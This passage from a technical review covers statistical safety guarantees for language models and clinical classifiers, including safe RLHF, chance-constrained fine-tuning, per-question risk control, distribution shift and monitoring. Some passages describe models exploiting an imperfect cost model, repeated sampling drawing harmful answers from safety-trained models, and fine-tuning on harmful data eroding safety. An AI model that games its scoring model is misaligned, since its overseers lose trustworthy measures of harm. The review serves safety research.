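Here $B$ is the batch size, $n_2$ is the number of held-out prompts, and $t$ is the Student's t quantile, about 1.28 at the 90% confidence level used in the experiments. With 4,000 held-out prompts, passing the test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. If $B$ counts the 128 answers that the four processors generate at each step, $K$ is about 0.5, roughly 25 times that margin. A model that meets the training constraint should therefore pass the test easily.

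The standard deviation causes the same difficulty with small batches here as it did in the standard-error margin, so Chittepu and colleagues use running estimates of the mean and standard deviation, which each processor computes from its last 256 answers and shares with the others. An unusually harmless answer still increases the spread of the scores, so with $K$ = 0.5, the penalty rises again for answers more than two standard deviations *below* the average cost.

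The method was tested on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The cost model rated 97% to 99% of the answers safe. GPT-4o mini also compared the answers with those of Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts. It judged the new method's answers more harmless on 46 prompts and less harmless on 29 for Llama, and on 49 and 33 for Qwen2.5-3B. If the two methods were equally harmless, gaps this large would occur by chance about 6% and 10% of the time. The evidence for greater helpfulness was stronger, with 55 wins to 30 losses for Llama and 57 to 29 for Qwen2.5-3B.

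To check the confidence level, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model, with resampled sets of 1,000 training examples. Every run returned a model that met the limit on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the 10% target. But no candidate failed the test, so the runs mainly show that the training constraint was cautious and leave open whether the test would have caught a bad model.

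### A low harm score is not the same as little harm

The guarantee concerns the cost model's score. The cost model learns from comparisons, using the formula

$$\mathbb{P}\{y_1 \text{ is judged more harmful than } y_2\} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2))}}.$$

A difference of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, but it could make a model that passes the safety test fail. The added constant could even differ between prompts, for instance if every answer to a medical question scored 5 points higher. A score of zero therefore doesn't mark the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that push the scores of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out.

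This makes their second experiment hard to interpret. They trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits from 0 down to −12. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the limits of −9 and −12. This shows the pessimistic constraint helps at strict limits, but the share of harmful answers that a limit of −12 allows is unknown.

Even with a well-anchored score, many harmless answers could still offset a few very harmful ones in the average.

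Training can also widen the gap between the score and real harm, because it rewards the language model for any answer that scores low, including harmful ones that the cost model underrates. Researchers have seen this with reward models, whose scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. Testing on fresh prompts doesn't reveal the problem if the same cost model scores the answers. The hospital would need people to judge them. If the judges found no harm in the answers to 299 fresh prompts, that would support the hospital's 1% limit at 95% confidence, by the judges' standards of harm.

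These guarantees assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, acknowledges that its models may not stay safe as people find new ways around safety training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still lists certifying safe deployment among the field's open problems.

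Other recent work tries to control the worst answers instead of the average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on training methods that maximise the CVaR of the reward, which is the average reward over the worst answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, want the new model's cost to be lower than a reference model's at every percentile. In practice they require

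$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)\big)\,dq \ge \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost at percentile $q$ and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. This adds up the percentiles that improve and ignores those that get worse. If the cost falls by 1 across the lower 99% of the distribution and rises by 100 in the worst 1%, the integral is still 0.99. Extra weight on the high percentiles reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In experiments, the method produced more harmless answers than Safe RLHF did, including on a separate set of harmful prompts. But the constraint has no confidence level, and it still depends on a learned cost model.

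### Limiting how many safe answers get worse

Training a safe model for a new task can undo its safety training, even if the new data are harmless. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint to limit the damage. They start with 5,000 prompts, each with a stored safe answer. For each pair they measure

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\theta_0}(\tilde y_i \mid \tilde x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid \tilde x_i),$$

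where $\pi_{\theta_0}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the stored answer $\tilde y_i$ before and after the new training. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the answer has become less likely. At most a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs may have $\Delta_i$ above a threshold $\tau$. (Their symbol for this share is $\alpha$.) With their main settings of $\tau$ = 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ = 5%, at most 250 of the 5,000 answers may lose more than about a tenth of their original probability.

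This puts little direct limit on what else the model might write. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so a model could keep all 5,000 stored answers as likely as before and still change most of what it writes. The method relies on the model treating similar answers alike.

To enforce the constraint, Entesari and Fazlyab correct each training step. Let $b$ be the gradient of the loss on the new task, $g$ the value of a smooth version of the constraint, and $a$ the gradient of $g$. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction $-b$. The method instead finds the direction $d$ that is closest to $-b$ and satisfies

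$$a \cdot d \le -\kappa g.$$

This condition limits how fast $g$ can rise. A step of size $\eta$ changes $g$ by about $\eta\,a\cdot d$, so with their choice of $\kappa = 1/\eta$, the value after the step is at most about zero. If $-b$ already satisfies the condition, training proceeds as usual. Otherwise the closest acceptable direction lies on the boundary, and the shortest path from $-b$ to the boundary runs parallel to $a$. So $d = -b - \lambda a$ for some $\lambda > 0$. Substituting this into $a \cdot d = -\kappa g$ gives

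$$\lambda = \frac{\kappa g - a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2}.$$

For example, suppose there are two parameters, with $-b = (1, 0)$ and $a = (1, 1)$, and the constraint is at its limit ($g = 0$). The ordinary step would raise $g$. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.5$ and $d = (0.5, -0.5)$, which keeps half the movement in the first parameter and leaves $g$ unchanged. The algorithm calculates $\lambda$ afresh at each step, whereas in the multiplier methods described earlier, $\lambda$ builds up over many steps.

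The correction keeps the model within the constraint only if the steps are tiny and the gradients exact. In the experiments, each step estimated the constraint from 10 stored answers, so 5% of the sample was only half an answer. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that noise in these estimates can cause violations and suggest an extra margin. They also used AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each parameter's update, so the actual step may not satisfy the condition.

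### The published settings limit an average

The smooth version of the constraint is the hinge with an adjustable slope $\beta$:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\ 1+\beta(\Delta_i - \tau)\big) - \varepsilon \le 0.$$

With $\tau$ = 0.1 and $\beta$ = 10, the expression $1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau)$ is just $10\Delta_i$. Dividing by 10 leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\Delta_i) \le 0.005.$$

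By Markov's inequality, the share of answers with $\Delta_i$ above 0.1 is then at most 0.005/0.1, or 5%. So at these settings the method limits the average of the positive changes, although Entesari and Fazlyab present it as an alternative to limiting averages. It is stricter than limiting an ordinary average because answers that become more likely can't offset those that become less likely. But it gives every answer with a positive $\Delta_i$ the same weight in the gradient, however large $\Delta_i$ is. A single answer could also have $\Delta_i$ = 25, making it about 70 billion times less likely, if none of the other 4,999 became less likely.

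The chosen share also had little effect on measured harm. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied $\varepsilon$ from 1% to 20% on one model and task, the share of harmful answers stayed between 30% and 32%, with no clear trend. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 should have a much larger effect, because the constraint then requires the stored answers to become far more likely than they were at the start, but measured harm was still 30%. A developer therefore can't use $\varepsilon$ to choose how much harm to allow.

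### Results after training on harmful data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, sorting news by topic and solving school mathematics problems. They first trained each model on the 5,000 safe answers to create the reference model. They then trained it on 1,000 examples for the new task, after replacing half of them with harmful material. A classifier judged the answers to 700 harmful prompts that the models hadn't seen. For each model after the new training, the table gives the share of those answers that the classifier flagged and the share of mathematics problems that the model solved, averaged over three runs.

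| Model | Reference: flagged / solved | Ordinary training: flagged / solved | Chance-constrained: flagged / solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35% / 17% | 64% / 63% | 36% / 27% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 55% / 25% | 68% / 30% | 55% / 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% / 18% | 89% / 36% | 79% / 27% |

The method kept harm close to the reference level for all three models, and on the other two tasks as well. On the smallest model, harm stayed nearly constant when the harmful share of the training data rose from 5% to 50%. Compared with ordinary training, however, each step took about twice as long, and two of the models were much less accurate in mathematics.

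Of the seven other defences tested, SafeLoRA and AsFT controlled harm about as well as the chance-constrained method, and SafeLoRA had less harm on all three tasks for the 9-billion-parameter model. But they were less accurate. On the smallest model, each solved about 14% of the mathematics problems, compared with 27% for the chance-constrained method. The 27% result varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

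Keeping a model close to its reference is only useful if the reference is safe, and the classifier flagged between 35% and 79% of the reference models' answers as harmful. For two of the three models, the initial safety training had increased the share of flagged answers, and the method preserved that increase.

Entesari and Fazlyab prove nothing about prompts outside the list of 5,000. Their constraint is a form of sample-average training, with no margin for sampling error and no test on fresh data. The reference model had also trained on the same 5,000 answers, so it may have learned them unusually well, and changes in their probability may not be typical of other answers. A developer could add a guarantee by testing the finished model on new pairs. If none of 59 fresh answers had $\Delta_i$ above 0.1, the developer could be 95% confident that at most 5% of such answers do. The guarantee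 would still cover only the probability of stored answers, not harm.

### A violation budget for each question

A chatbot whose answers are rarely harmful overall can still give harmful answers to a particular question most of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent 313 harmful requests to each of five safety-trained models. Few requests produced a harmful answer when each model answered once, choosing the most likely word at every step. Many more did when the models sampled answers randomly and repeatedly, in some cases only after thousands of attempts. Repeated sampling could also change how the models ranked by safety.

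Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, sets a separate limit for each question $x$. Let $R(x)$ be the probability that a random answer to $x$ is invalid, for example because it states something false. The system should answer only if it can establish that $R(x) \le \varepsilon$. It generates answers one at a time, has an automatic checker judge each one, and after $n$ answers computes the invalid share $\hat R_n$ and a margin

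$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\log_2(2n)/\alpha\big)}{2n}}.$$

If $\hat R_n + r_n \le \varepsilon$, the system generates one more answer and gives that to the user. If $\hat R_n - r_n > \varepsilon$, it declines to answer because the question is too risky. Otherwise it keeps generating answers, and declines if it reaches a maximum number without meeting either condition. The margin $r_n$ is larger than Hoeffding's for a fixed sample because the system checks the result after every answer, which gives it many chances to stop on a lucky run.

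The procedure needs no training or access to the model's parameters, and it can end early on questions that are clearly safe or clearly risky. But it needs many answers when the limit is small. For $\alpha$ = 5%, the table compares how many consecutive valid answers this margin requires with how many an exact binomial test of fixed size requires.

| Limit for one question | Sequential margin | Fixed-size exact test |
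|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 | 6 |
| 5% | About 1,220 | 59 |
| 1% | About 32,300 | 299 |

For the hospital's 1% limit, even with the exact test, the hospital would have to generate and check 299 answers before replying to one question. It could do this in advance for a short list of common questions, but not for everything patients ask.

Mohandas tested the method on Llama-3.3-70B, run on a commercial service, with a limit of 40% and at most 40 answers per question. The model was much larger than in the training experiments, but the questions were short factual ones written for the test, not requests from real users. The system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, many of which were unanswerable, such as questions about future events. The checker found no errors in the system's answers. Two common alternatives, which rely on the model's confidence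 or on agreement between its answers, accepted nearly every question and often gave invalid answers to the hard ones.

These results are weak evidence for the guarantee. A limit of 40% is too loose for most uses, and Mohandas doesn't report how many questions the test included. The sample counts also don't match the published formula. The system accepted easy questions after an average of 9.3 answers, but the formula requires at least 17. It rejected hard questions after an average of 6.1 answers, but the formula requires at least 7 even if every answer is invalid. The experiment must have used a different margin or stopping rule.

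### The checker sets the meaning of the guarantee

The procedure limits the share of answers that the *checker* marks as invalid. Suppose 8% of the answers to a question are wrong and the checker catches half of them. The measured rate is then 4%, so with enough samples the system will certify the question under a 5% limit. More samples make this mistake more likely because they reduce the uncertainty around the 4% rate. Mohandas names reliance on an automatic checker as an important limitation.

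Giving the user a new, unchecked answer is also odd when the system has just generated many that the checker approved. The new answer keeps the proof simple because it is independent of the earlier ones. But in the example, 8% of unchecked answers are wrong, compared with about 4% of those that pass the checker. If the checker caught every error, returning an approved answer would eliminate errors.

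The answers to a question must also be independent of each other. If a service stores its first answer and repeats it, 17 valid answers provide no more evidence than one.

Setting thresholds once for all questions takes much less computation. *MultiRisk* (2025) uses calibration data to set thresholds on several scores at once, including one from Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text. The system refuses to answer when a score exceeds its threshold. Over a wide range of limits, its answers had a lower average cost than those from Learn then Test. The hospital could use this method for every question, but the limits would apply across questions rather than to each one, and they would still depend on the classifier.

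The risk from each answer adds up over a conversation. *TRACE* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of at least one unsafe answer, which is the sum of the probabilities for each turn. If each of 50 answers has a 1% chance of being harmful, the bound is 50%, and if the answers are independent, the actual figure is about 39%. To keep the chance of any harmful answer in 50 turns below 5%, the hospital would need a limit of 0.1% per answer, which requires 2,995 clean test cases instead of 299. Those cases should include answers from late in conversations, because earlier turns can change how the model responds.

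## Keeping the guarantee when deployment differs from the data

Every guarantee so far assumes that future patients come from the same population as the hospital's records. That assumption fails if the neighbourhood ages, the hospital buys a new scanner or doctors start referring different people. It also fails if the model's decisions change what happens to patients. Collecting more records from the old population doesn't correct for any of these changes.

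Suppose, as before, that a fifth of healthy patients are 65 or older, and that the model flags 30% of them and 5% of the younger ones, for an overall false-alarm rate of 10%. If the share of healthy patients who are 65 or older rises to 30%, the false-alarm rate rises to 12.5%, even though the model flags each age group at the same rate as before.

### A ball that doesn't shrink

The calibrated constraint makes the model meet the cap under every reweighting in a divergence ball of radius $\rho/n$. At 95% confidence, the radius is 0.0011 for 2,500 healthy patients and 0.000011 for 250,000. The ball shrinks because it covers only sampling error. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the radius falls to zero as data accumulate, the robust problem eventually becomes the ordinary one under the true distribution. That is appropriate if the distribution stays the same, but if it might change, the hospital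 needs a fixed radius, because adding data on past patients doesn't make future patients more like them.

With a fixed radius $R$, the worst reweighting adds a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the standard error:

$$\bar g + \sqrt{R}\,\hat\sigma.$$

If $R$ = 0.01 and a model flags 9% of the healthy patients on file, the standard deviation is 28.6 percentage points, so the worst case is 9 + 2.9, or 11.9%. Each flagged patient counts as 1.32 people there. To keep the worst case within the cap, the measured rate must fall to about 7.4%, or 184 of the 2,500 patients, and a larger sample wouldn't raise that limit.

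Allowing for sampling error as well, at 95% confidence, lowers the target to about 6.6%, or 164 patients. At the earlier rate of 25 extra errors per 10,000 patients for each point of tightening, this target would add about 85 errors, compared with 24 for the calibrated constraint.

### Which changes each ball allows

A radius of 0.01 means little until the hospital translates it into a change that it can picture. If a group's share of the patients goes from $q$ to $q'$ and nothing else changes, the chi-squared divergence is

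$$\frac{(q'-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

A radius of 0.01 covers a rise in the share of older patients from 20% to 24%. At 24%, the model that flags 5% of younger and 30% of older patients has a false-alarm rate of 11%. But the worst case in the ball is 13%, because the ball also contains reweightings that give more weight to exactly the patients the model flags, whatever their age. A hospital that worries only about age doesn't need protection against those reweightings.

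The ball also leaves out some changes, since reweighting can't add a kind of patient who isn't on file. If a new scanner adds a small amount to every reading, so that the new readings match none of the old ones, the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

A Wasserstein ball handles the scanner better. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the records must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the scanner shifts every reading by 0.1 units, the distance is at most 0.1. For a quantity that changes smoothly with the record, the worst case in the ball raises the average by at most the steepest slope times the radius. The sigmoid surrogate has a slope of at most 1/4, so moving the scores by 0.1 on average raises its average by at most 2.5 percentage points.

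A flag has no such limit on its slope, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Suppose the model flags 9% of healthy patients, and the 25 patients just under the threshold are on average 0.05 below it. Raising only those 25 scores to the threshold brings the rate to 10%, and the average movement over all 2,500 patients is 0.0005. The hospital therefore uses up its whole margin at a radius 200 times smaller than the one it needs to cover the scanner. But if the scanner lowers every score, it causes no extra flags.

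Neither ball handles a small group of completely unfamiliar patients well. Kuhn and colleagues describe a contamination model from robust statistics, in which a fraction of the observed data comes from an arbitrary distribution. The hospital could apply the same idea to its future patients. If up to 3% of them may be of any kind, then in the worst case the model flags all of these patients, so the rate among the rest must be at most 7.2%.

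### Where a radius could come from

Data from a single period isn't enough to estimate how much the next period will differ. A hospital with several years of records could measure the divergence between one year and the next, or between its own patients and those of other hospitals, and use the largest value as the radius. But a divergence computed from age alone is never larger than the divergence between the full records, and is usually smaller, so a radius based on a few summary figures may be too small.

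It is often more informative to work backwards from the cap to the largest change a model can withstand. A model with a measured rate of 9% reaches the cap at a radius of 0.0012, which corresponds to an older share of only 21.4%. One with a measured rate of 7.4% can withstand an older share of 24%. The hospital can then ask its staff whether such a change is likely. Their answer is a judgement that the 95% confidence level doesn't cover, because that level accounts only for sampling error. The level applies if the change stays inside the ball, and the training data give no probability for that.

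### When only the mix of patients changes

A hospital that knows what will change can do much better than guard against everything in a ball. Suppose it is opening a clinic where 30% of healthy patients are 65 or older, compared with 20% on file. It can give each older patient a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and each younger one a weight of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. In general, if $P$ is the old distribution and $Q$ the new one,

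$$\mathbb{E}_Q[g(\theta; Z)] = \mathbb{E}_P[w(Z)\,g(\theta; Z)], \qquad w(Z) = \frac{Q(Z)}{P(Z)}.$$

This method is called importance weighting. The weighted average is an ordinary average over records, so it can be used in a calibrated constraint or a safety test. Weighting loses some precision. As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted records give the same precision as $n/(1+D)$ unweighted ones, where $D$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. For the new clinic, the 2,500 patients are equivalent to about 2,350 unweighted ones. If 60% of the clinic's patients were older, the same 2,500 would be equivalent to 1,250.

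The weights are correct only if patients at the clinic resemble patients on file in the same age group. Researchers use the term "demographic shift" for a change in which only the groups' shares differ.

In 2022, Giguere and co-authors built Shifty, a Seldonian algorithm for this problem. It works when the user knows each group's share at deployment or only a range for each share. Suppose the hospital tests a candidate model on 1,000 younger and 250 older healthy patients, and it flags 6% of the younger group and 14% of the older. To be safe over a range of mixes, the upper confidence bound on the share of healthy patients flagged must be under the cap for every mix in the range.

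| Older share in use | Estimated false-alarm rate | Upper bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| 30% | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 10.8% |

The candidate passes if the hospital expects an older share between 20% and 30%, and fails if the share could reach 40%. The bound rises faster than the estimate because it relies more heavily on the 250 older patients as the older share grows.

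Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the Shifty experiments on the same two data sets, Adult and a Brazilian one, and roughly reproduced the results. They couldn't compare exact values because the original paper reported its results only in figures. They also questioned the claim that Shifty loses no accuracy once it has enough data, because Shifty and its competitors used different classifiers and optimisation methods. Shifty should in theory work with any model, but the published code used only a gradient-free search method, which takes more time, computing power and data.

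The need to know the new shares, or at least a range for them, is the main practical objection to Shifty. *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* (2022) raises it and proposes a certificate that doesn't use this information. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, instead make the model's behaviour nearly independent of the mix. If a model flags a share $r_0$ of one group and $r_1$ of the other, and the second group makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the overall flag rate is

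$$r_0 + \pi\,(r_1 - r_0).$$

This is a straight line in $\pi$ whose slope is the demographic parity gap. A small gap keeps the line flat, but the line can still be at the wrong level. Taturyan and colleagues therefore choose a target rate and limit the line's average squared distance from that rate over a range of mixes. They train 30 logistic regressions on differently weighted versions of the data, then find the combination with the lowest loss that meets the limit.

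Their theorem bounds the distance from the target for every mix in the range at once. Suppose the mixes are spread evenly over the range and the root-mean-square distance is at most 1 point. Ignoring sampling error, the rate is then within 1 point of the target in the middle of the range and within 2.7 points at the ends.

To test this on a real change, Taturyan and colleagues trained models on income data from California and applied them to 11 other US states with different racial compositions. Their method stayed closest to the target rate in all 11. Two standard fairness methods drifted below the target in states with a larger share of white residents. The new method's rate still varied somewhat, because the theory assumes that only racial composition changes, and the states differ in other ways too. On the Adult data, the method lost more accuracy than its competitors when demographic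 parity had to be nearly exact.

### When the model's decisions change the outcomes

Deployment can also differ from the data because of the system itself, since a system that chooses treatments determines which outcomes the hospital observes. Suppose the hospital has been ordering an invasive follow-up test for a random 20% of flagged patients and a simple one for the rest. Serious complications follow 10% of the invasive tests and 1% of the simple ones, so 2.8% of flagged patients have a serious complication. A new policy (a rule that gives each possible action a probability) would order the invasive test for 40% of flagged patients.

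The hospital can estimate the new policy's complication rate without trying it. It counts each patient who had the invasive test as 0.4/0.2 = 2 people and each of the others as 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted complication rate is 4.6%. This use of importance weights is called off-policy evaluation, and the insulin study used a form of it. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies the Seldonian approach to a related problem where a classifier's predictions affect people's later circumstances. The method learns from historical data and doesn't need a formula that links predictions to their effects.

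Off-policy evaluation works well for single decisions but badly for long sequences of them. If the hospital makes one such choice at each of 50 visits, a patient's weight is the product of 50 factors, each either 2 or 0.75. The average squared weight is 1.25 for one visit and $1.25^T$ for $T$ visits.

| Visits | Average squared weight | What 2,500 recorded sequences are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2,000 |
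| 10 | 9.3 | 268 |
| 20 | 87 | 29 |
| 50 | 70,000 | Less than one |

A patient would typically have 20 invasive tests in 50 visits under the new policy, but only about two patients in 2,500 had that many under the old one. Nearly all the information about the new policy comes from those two patients, and if the data include no such patients, the estimated harm will probably be too low.

### How far a new policy may move from a safe one

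The hospital doesn't have to choose between the old policy and the new one. Conformal policy control, which Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, introduced, uses data from a safe policy to find an acceptable policy between the two. If $\pi_0$ is the safe policy and $\pi_1$ the new one, the method limits the probability of each action $a$ for a patient $x$ to a multiple $\beta$ of its probability under the safe policy, and then rescales:

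$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi_1(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

In the example, $\beta$ = 0.75 reproduces the old policy, with 20% invasive tests, and $\beta$ = 2 gives the new one, with 40%. At $\beta$ = 1.5, the values before rescaling are 0.6 and 0.3, so the invasive share is a third after rescaling. This is 1.67 times the old policy's share, somewhat more than $\beta$, because of the rescaling.

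To choose $\beta$, the algorithm starts with a small value, which keeps the policy close to the safe one, and gradually increases it. At each step it estimates the harm using importance weights and adds a worst-case allowance for the next patient, as conformal risk control does. It stops when the total exceeds the limit and uses the last $\beta$ that stayed within it. If the hospital will accept complications in up to 4% of flagged patients, the ideal value is $\beta$ = 1.5. With 1,250 flagged patients on file, the allowance is about 0.13 percentage points, so the chosen $\beta$ would usually be slightly smaller.

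Because the same data both estimate the harm and determine $\beta$, Prinster and colleagues need a stability condition. If replacing one record changes $\beta$ by a relative amount $s$ on average, the limit is $r$ and the largest possible loss is $B$, they prove that the expected loss is at most

$$r + \max(r,\ B-r)\,s.$$

With a 4% limit, $B$ = 1 and $s$ = 1%, the bound is about 5%.

Like conformal risk control, the method limits harm only on average and offers no confidence level. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these require too much computation, so in practice the algorithm uses approximations. The theorem also assumes that the patients stay the same and that only the policy for choosing actions changes.

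In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Conformal policy control kept that share near the chosen limit, and with limits above 60% it found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled version, probably because it wasted fewer trials. In another experiment, on choosing which data to label, it held violations to a 20% limit on three data sets. These results suggest that control need not slow learning down, though a 60% violation rate would be far from safe in a hospital.

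### Limiting harm over a whole sequence

A limit on each decision can still allow too much harm to build up in one patient. A chance-constrained Markov decision process puts the limit on the total instead. At each time $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and incurs a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$, and the requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}\Big\{\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) > d\Big\} \le \varepsilon,$$

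where $d$ is a budget and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, check this requirement with a table. Each entry is the probability of overrunning the budget, given the current state, the budget that remains and the time. They fill in the table backwards from the end.

Suppose a patient has two visits left and one unit of harm budget. The patient has a 20% chance of being unwell at each visit, and testing an unwell patient uses one unit. Under a policy that always tests, the chance of an overrun at the last visit is 20% if the budget is already gone and zero if one unit remains. The budget is gone by then only if the patient was unwell at the first visit, which has a 20% chance. The overall chance of an overrun is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which meets a 5% limit.

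The 20% is an estimate, so Lu and Yi use the worst transition probabilities within a divergence ball around the observed frequencies. If the ball includes 25%, the chance of an overrun can reach 6.25% and the policy fails. With two states and two actions, their formula requires about 1,700 observations of each state-action pair to exclude 25% at the 95% level. An ordinary one-sided interval for a single probability would require about 170. With the larger number, the guarantee holds for all four pairs and every policy the table can describe, including one chosen after looking at the data.

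This avoids the multiplying weights of off-policy evaluation. A new policy changes how often patients reach each state, but not what happens after a given action in a given state, so the hospital can use the same observations to check any policy. But the hospital must be able to observe every action in every state as often as it likes, which usually requires a simulator. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, few possible next states from each one, and a solver that can find a nearly optimal policy among those that pass. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "unresolved", which is similar to No Solution Found.

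Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the chance of too much overload on the lines had to be at most 15%. With 1,500 observations of each state and action, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best acceptable policy every time. A rival method limited the expected overload strictly enough for Markov's inequality to guarantee the chance constraint. It returned no policy with 10,000 observations or fewer, and even with perfect knowledge its operating benefit would have been 0.2% lower. On this problem, the certificate's main advantage was needing less data.

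### What monitoring can catch

All these methods protect only against changes that somebody anticipated, so the hospital also has to monitor the model in use. Suppose the hospital sees 500 healthy patients a month, and the older share rises unnoticed to 30%, which raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 12.5%. A sensible rule is to flag the model in any month with 62 or more false alarms, because a model exactly at the 10% cap has less than a 5% chance of reaching that number. This rule would flag the changed model in about 55% of months. But a model that stays exactly at the cap also has about a 44% chance of being flagged at least once in a year.

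A running score that starts at 1 solves the problem of repeated checks. Each flagged healthy patient multiplies the score by 1.25, and each unflagged healthy patient multiplies it by 0.972. These factors are the ratios of each outcome's probability under a 12.5% rate to its probability under a 10% rate. While the true rate is at most 10%, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. At a true rate of 12.5%, the score takes about 900 healthy patients to reach 20, or a little under two months. By then, about 23 more healthy people have been flagged than the cap allows. Conformal martingales, which Prinster and colleagues recommend for detecting changes in the incoming cases, apply the same principle to how unusual new cases are compared with the calibration data.

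The monitor can only work as fast as diagnoses arrive. If it takes six months to confirm who was healthy, the hospital will have seen another 3,000 healthy patients and flagged 75 too many before the alarm sounds. The hospital may also never learn the diagnoses of people the model didn't flag, unless it tests a random sample of them. Ages and scanner readings are available immediately, but they are an imperfect substitute because a change in them may be harmless, and the link between the readings and the disease can change while the readings look the same.

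After an alarm, the hospital can return to its old model or set a new threshold on recent patients. Setting a new threshold takes two and a half months of data from 1,250 healthy patients and gives a 95% guarantee, provided the population has stopped changing. If the population is still drifting, the guarantee covers patients from the past few months but not future ones. Each new threshold also has a 5% risk of breaking the cap, so a hospital that resets it four times a year has up to a 20% chance of using at least one that does.

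## Choosing the level, paying for it and checking the claim

A hospital that trains for 99% confidence instead of 95% gets a less accurate model. The hospital can estimate the loss in accuracy from the normal quantile, the Lagrange multiplier and the standard error of the constraint. Training already produces the last two.

### The price of a confidence level

Let $F(\theta)$ be the true average loss and $G(\theta)$ the true value of the constraint. At the best compliant model $\theta^\star$, the only way to reduce the loss further is to break the cap, so the two gradients point in opposite directions: $\nabla F(\theta^\star) = -\lambda^\star \nabla G(\theta^\star)$. For a trained model near $\theta^\star$, this gives

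$$F(\hat\theta_n) - F(\theta^\star) \approx -\lambda^\star\, G(\hat\theta_n).$$

Under the calibrated constraint, $G(\hat\theta_n)$ centres on a point $z_\alpha$ standard errors below zero. The average price of the guarantee is therefore

$$\text{extra loss} \approx \lambda^\star \, z_\alpha\, \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

With the hospital's multiplier of 0.25 and standard error of 0.6 points, each standard error of margin adds about 15 errors per 10,000 patients. At high levels, the table shows slightly fewer extra errors than this calculation gives, because the standard error shrinks as the flagged rate falls.

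| Confidence level | $z_\alpha$ | Highest measured rate | Most flags among 2,500 | Extra errors per 10,000 | Price relative to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10.0% | 250 | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 9.6% | 240 | 10 | 42% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 9.3% | 231 | 19 | 79% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 9.1% | 226 | 24 | 100% |
| 97.5% | 1.96 | 8.9% | 222 | 28 | 118% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 8.7% | 217 | 33 | 139% |
| 99.5% | 2.58 | 8.6% | 213 | 36 | 153% |

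Going from 95% to 99.5% cuts the risk of a breach tenfold and increases the safety margin by only about half. But the higher levels depend more on the normal approximation. A fixed model with a true rate of exactly 10% would produce 213 or fewer flags in about 0.7% of samples, not the 0.5% the approximation gives.

The formula is a first-order estimate. If the loss and the constraint are convex, the true increase in loss is at least this large, because each further point of tightening raises the loss by at least as much as the last.

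The formula gives a negative value for a model with $G(\hat\theta_n) > 0$, which means that a model that breaks the cap is more accurate than the best compliant model. If a company trained one model for each of a thousand hospitals and then sold the most accurate one to all of them, it would probably pick one that flags too many healthy people.

### More data, and the case where no model qualifies

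The number of extra errors that come with requiring 95% confidence falls with the square root of the sample size. With 250 healthy patients on file, it is about 68 per 10,000 patients, compared with 24 with 2,500 on file and 8 with 25,000.

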